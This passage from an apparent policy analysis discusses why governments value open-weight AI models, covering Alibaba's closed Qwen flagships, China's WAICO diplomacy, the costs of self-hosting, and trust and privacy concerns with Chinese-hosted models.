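Open weights appeal to governments that don't want Washington or Beijing to control their AI. In Singapore, Sea-Lion's developers can keep running their Qwen editions whatever Alibaba or the two governments decide. Users of a closed model can lose access to it, as happened in June when a US order led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. Customers of Alibaba's closed models face the same kind of risk from Beijing.

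China has built some of its diplomacy on this appeal. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which aims to write international rules for AI. *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026), by the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, reports that all 29 founding members are countries of the Global South, including Indonesia, Brazil, Senegal and Russia. China also plans about 5,000 training opportunities through international groups where it has influence. Chatham House argues that these offers would matter little without good models, and that limits on foreign downloads would make the models less appealing.

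That seems right for a general limit, but Alibaba's closures alone have had no visible effect of this kind. The 29 countries joined after Alibaba had been selling closed flagships for more than three months. Many probably joined for training, trade or good relations with China. Those that cared about models could already download the smaller Qwen models, and the day before the Shanghai conference opened, Moonshot had promised to release the weights of Kimi K3.

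Downloading a model does not make a country fully independent. A ministry could probably afford about $29,000 a month for a server that runs the August flagship, but the server would need advanced chips, most likely American or Chinese ones, and engineers to keep it working. The saved model would also slowly become outdated, and the ministry would eventually want a new one from a supplier. Open weights give a government time to change suppliers, which is valuable even if it never becomes self-sufficient.

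Trust is a bigger obstacle for a closed Qwen than for an open one. Luong suggests that political and security concerns may explain why companies prefer American models for their products even when Chinese ones are nearly as good and much cheaper. She notes that Chinese models may censor some topics and that models hosted by Chinese companies raise privacy risks. Customers who have the weights can keep their data private and try to remove the censorship by fine-tuning, but Qwen4-Max customers can do neither.

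Buying through a middleman does not remove the problem. Schock reports that Qwen4-Max is available through OpenRouter and through Vercel, an American company that offers access to many models. These services can simplify payment and may hide the customer's name from Alibaba, but the text of each request has to reach a computer that runs the model. Alibaba controls that computer unless it has given someone else the weights. It could use a data centre in Singapore to keep the data outside China, but customers would still have to trust Alibaba.

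Alibaba could offer foreign governments a private copy of Qwen4-Max to run on their own servers. That would address the main objection to its API, which is that users must send their data to Alibaba, while keeping the weights away from competitors. But Beijing's October draft could require an export licence for such a copy, so a ministry in Jakarta that wanted one might need approval from Beijing too.
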